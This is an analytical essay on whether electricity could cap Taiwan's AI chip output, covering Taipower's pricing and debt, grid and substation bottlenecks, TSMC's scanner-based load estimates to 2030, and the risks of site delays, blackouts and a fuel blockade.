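Chipmakers used more electricity in 2025 while everyone else used less. Other users' demand fell because heavy industry was weak and the weather was mild, not because chipmakers outbid them. That year is evidence that fabs can expand by using spare supply, but it doesn't show that they can take electricity from other users.

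Households are better protected than factories because their members vote. If the government keeps prices low for everyone, Taipower pays instead. Its debt ratio had reached 91.6% by the end of May 2026. If gas plants supply the forecast growth in the chip industry's electricity use to 2035, and their electricity costs NT$1 per kWh more than the industry pays for it, Taipower would lose another NT$58 billion a year. In September 2025 the economy ministry said industrial tariffs already roughly covered costs, but that was before the Gulf war made gas more expensive.

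Higher charges for large users would shift the cost of growth back to the companies causing it. TrendForce suggests basing more of each large user's charges on its grid connection, peak demand and need for backup. Chipmakers would object, but on these figures they could afford the higher charges.

### Where money cannot buy power

TSMC may be willing to pay $2 for a kilowatt-hour, but in Taiwan it has few ways to offer that. A government committee sets Taipower's tariffs, so TSMC cannot get more power from the grid by outbidding other users, such as steel mills. It can sign contracts with wind and solar farms, install its own generators or pay for part of a substation, but a power line across other people's land needs planning permission, which TSMC cannot buy.

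Electricity that one user gives up may also be in the wrong place. Closing a steelworks in Kaohsiung would help TSMC's fabs in the same city, but it would not add capacity to a full substation in Taichung or Hsinchu. South Korea has the same problem with its east-coast power stations.

Politicians could refuse to let fabs take electricity from other users, particularly if people blamed chipmakers for blackouts or higher bills. So far they have mostly favoured fabs. When Taipower stopped approving large data centres in northern Taiwan, the rule did not cover fabs. During the 2021 drought, the government stopped irrigating large areas of farmland and compensated the farmers, while the fabs kept running.

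A water shortage is only partly comparable to a power shortage, because tanker trucks can supply a fab with water but not with 100 MW of electricity. Still, the drought suggests that if Taiwan ran short of power, its government would look for ways to protect its biggest exporters. Power lines and substations are therefore a more serious obstacle than prices or voters, since even a government that wants a fab to open has to wait for them to be built.

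### The case for a power limit and the case against

The most worrying argument about power is that it could become the limit in the 2030s because every other shortage is easier to fix. ASML can add 30% to its capacity in a year, TSMC can build a fab in two or three, and other companies can package chips. As these limits ease, chipmakers will need electricity sooner, but a big new power station can still take more than ten years.

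Taiwan's isolated grid, imported gas and crowded local networks make an electricity limit more plausible. Chipmakers also give little warning of new fabs. TSMC announced its additional Tainan fab about a year and a half before production is due to start, which is too late to build a power station for it. The company's January forecast for AI revenue may also be too low. In July, Wei said only that demand was "stronger than what we said before".

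However, each AI chip takes little electricity to make and is very valuable. TSMC can save some electricity through efficiency and redirect some from phone chips to AI chips. It also knows more about future demand than it announces. Wei says that developing a process, preparing the capacity and reaching high volume takes more than five years. TSMC can therefore discuss likely loads with Taipower long before it chooses each building site.

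TSMC can also build outside Taiwan. In July it added $100 billion to its planned investment in Arizona, bringing the total to $265 billion, and Wei expected the added money to pay for four or more additional fabs and packaging plants. By October it had sent a team to assess sites in Texas. These plants will take years to make much difference to Taiwan, but they give the company an alternative if a site in Taiwan cannot get power.

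Scanner deliveries can be used to test the two cases against each other. If ASML delivers 65 low-NA scanners in 2026, 85 in 2027, and 110 a year in 2028 and 2029, and TSMC keeps the 43% share that TD Cowen expects for 2027, TSMC will receive about 160 over the four years. At 12 MW of fab power per scanner, the fabs that use them would need about 2 GW.

If TSMC keeps its present 55% share, it would account for about 1.8 GW of the 3.2 GW that Taipower expects the chip industry to add between 2026 and 2030. The scanners would need slightly more than that if TSMC used them all for new capacity in Taiwan, but some will go to Arizona and Japan. If a fifth go there, the Taiwanese fabs would need about 1.6 GW.

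So Taipower is planning for about as much growth as the supply of scanners allows. The match is rough, because it depends on guesses about scanner speed and the number of exposures, and because packaging plants add load without using any EUV scanners. Still, TSMC is unlikely to use much more electricity than Taipower forecasts before 2030, because it would need many more scanners than ASML plans to make, or would have to run them much faster.

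The case against a power limit is therefore stronger until about 2030. After that, the comparison is not much help, because ASML can keep expanding and Taiwan's supply depends on whether gas plants open on time and how quickly old coal plants close.

### A ceiling, a delay or a sudden stop

Electricity would cap AI chip output if chipmakers had the scanners, buildings and orders to make more AI chips but could not get enough power anywhere suitable. This is unlikely before 2030. It is possible in the mid-2030s if AI chip output grows tenfold, Taiwan's gas programme runs late and South Korea fails to build its long-distance power lines. Even then, chipmakers could probably keep AI production growing for a while by making fewer phone and computer chips, because AI customers pay more. An early sign would be Taipower refusing new connections to fabs across Taiwan, as it has done for data centres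 in the north.

Delays at particular sites are much more likely, and some are close to certain over a decade of building. If a late substation delayed the opening of a 30,000-wafer-a-month fab by a year, TSMC would lose 360,000 wafers. That is more than a quarter of the wafers from its 3 nm lines that went to AI chips in a year at the late-2026 rate.

The loss of AI chips would normally be smaller. A new fab fills up gradually, so it can start with part of its power supply, and TSMC can give AI customers priority on its existing lines. Because scanners are in short supply, TSMC could also install some of the delayed fab's machines in other fabs, if it had the clean-room space. A delay would hurt most in the next few years, when TSMC's other fabs are full and customers have no other supplier to turn to.

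A grid fault or a fuel cut-off could suddenly halt chip production. Another large blackout in Taiwan is quite likely in the next ten years. It would temporarily reduce chip supply but would not change how much the industry could make afterwards.

A long fuel cut-off is far less likely but would be far more serious. Without gas, Taiwan's other power plants could produce around 147 TWh a year at their usual rate, and the chip industry uses 52 TWh. The government could in principle keep every fab running, but everyone else would have only about 40% of their normal supply. No government could keep that up for long, because hospitals, water pumps and food storage also need power.

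In a blockade, Taiwan's fabs might run out of imported chemicals, gases or spare parts before they ran out of electricity, and they would still need to ship finished chips off the island. TSMC expected revenue of about $53 billion in the last quarter of 2026, or $580 million a day, most of it from fabs in Taiwan. Production would take months to recover after power returned. South Korea's memory makers could keep working, but much of their HBM would go unused until other sites made enough leading-edge processors.
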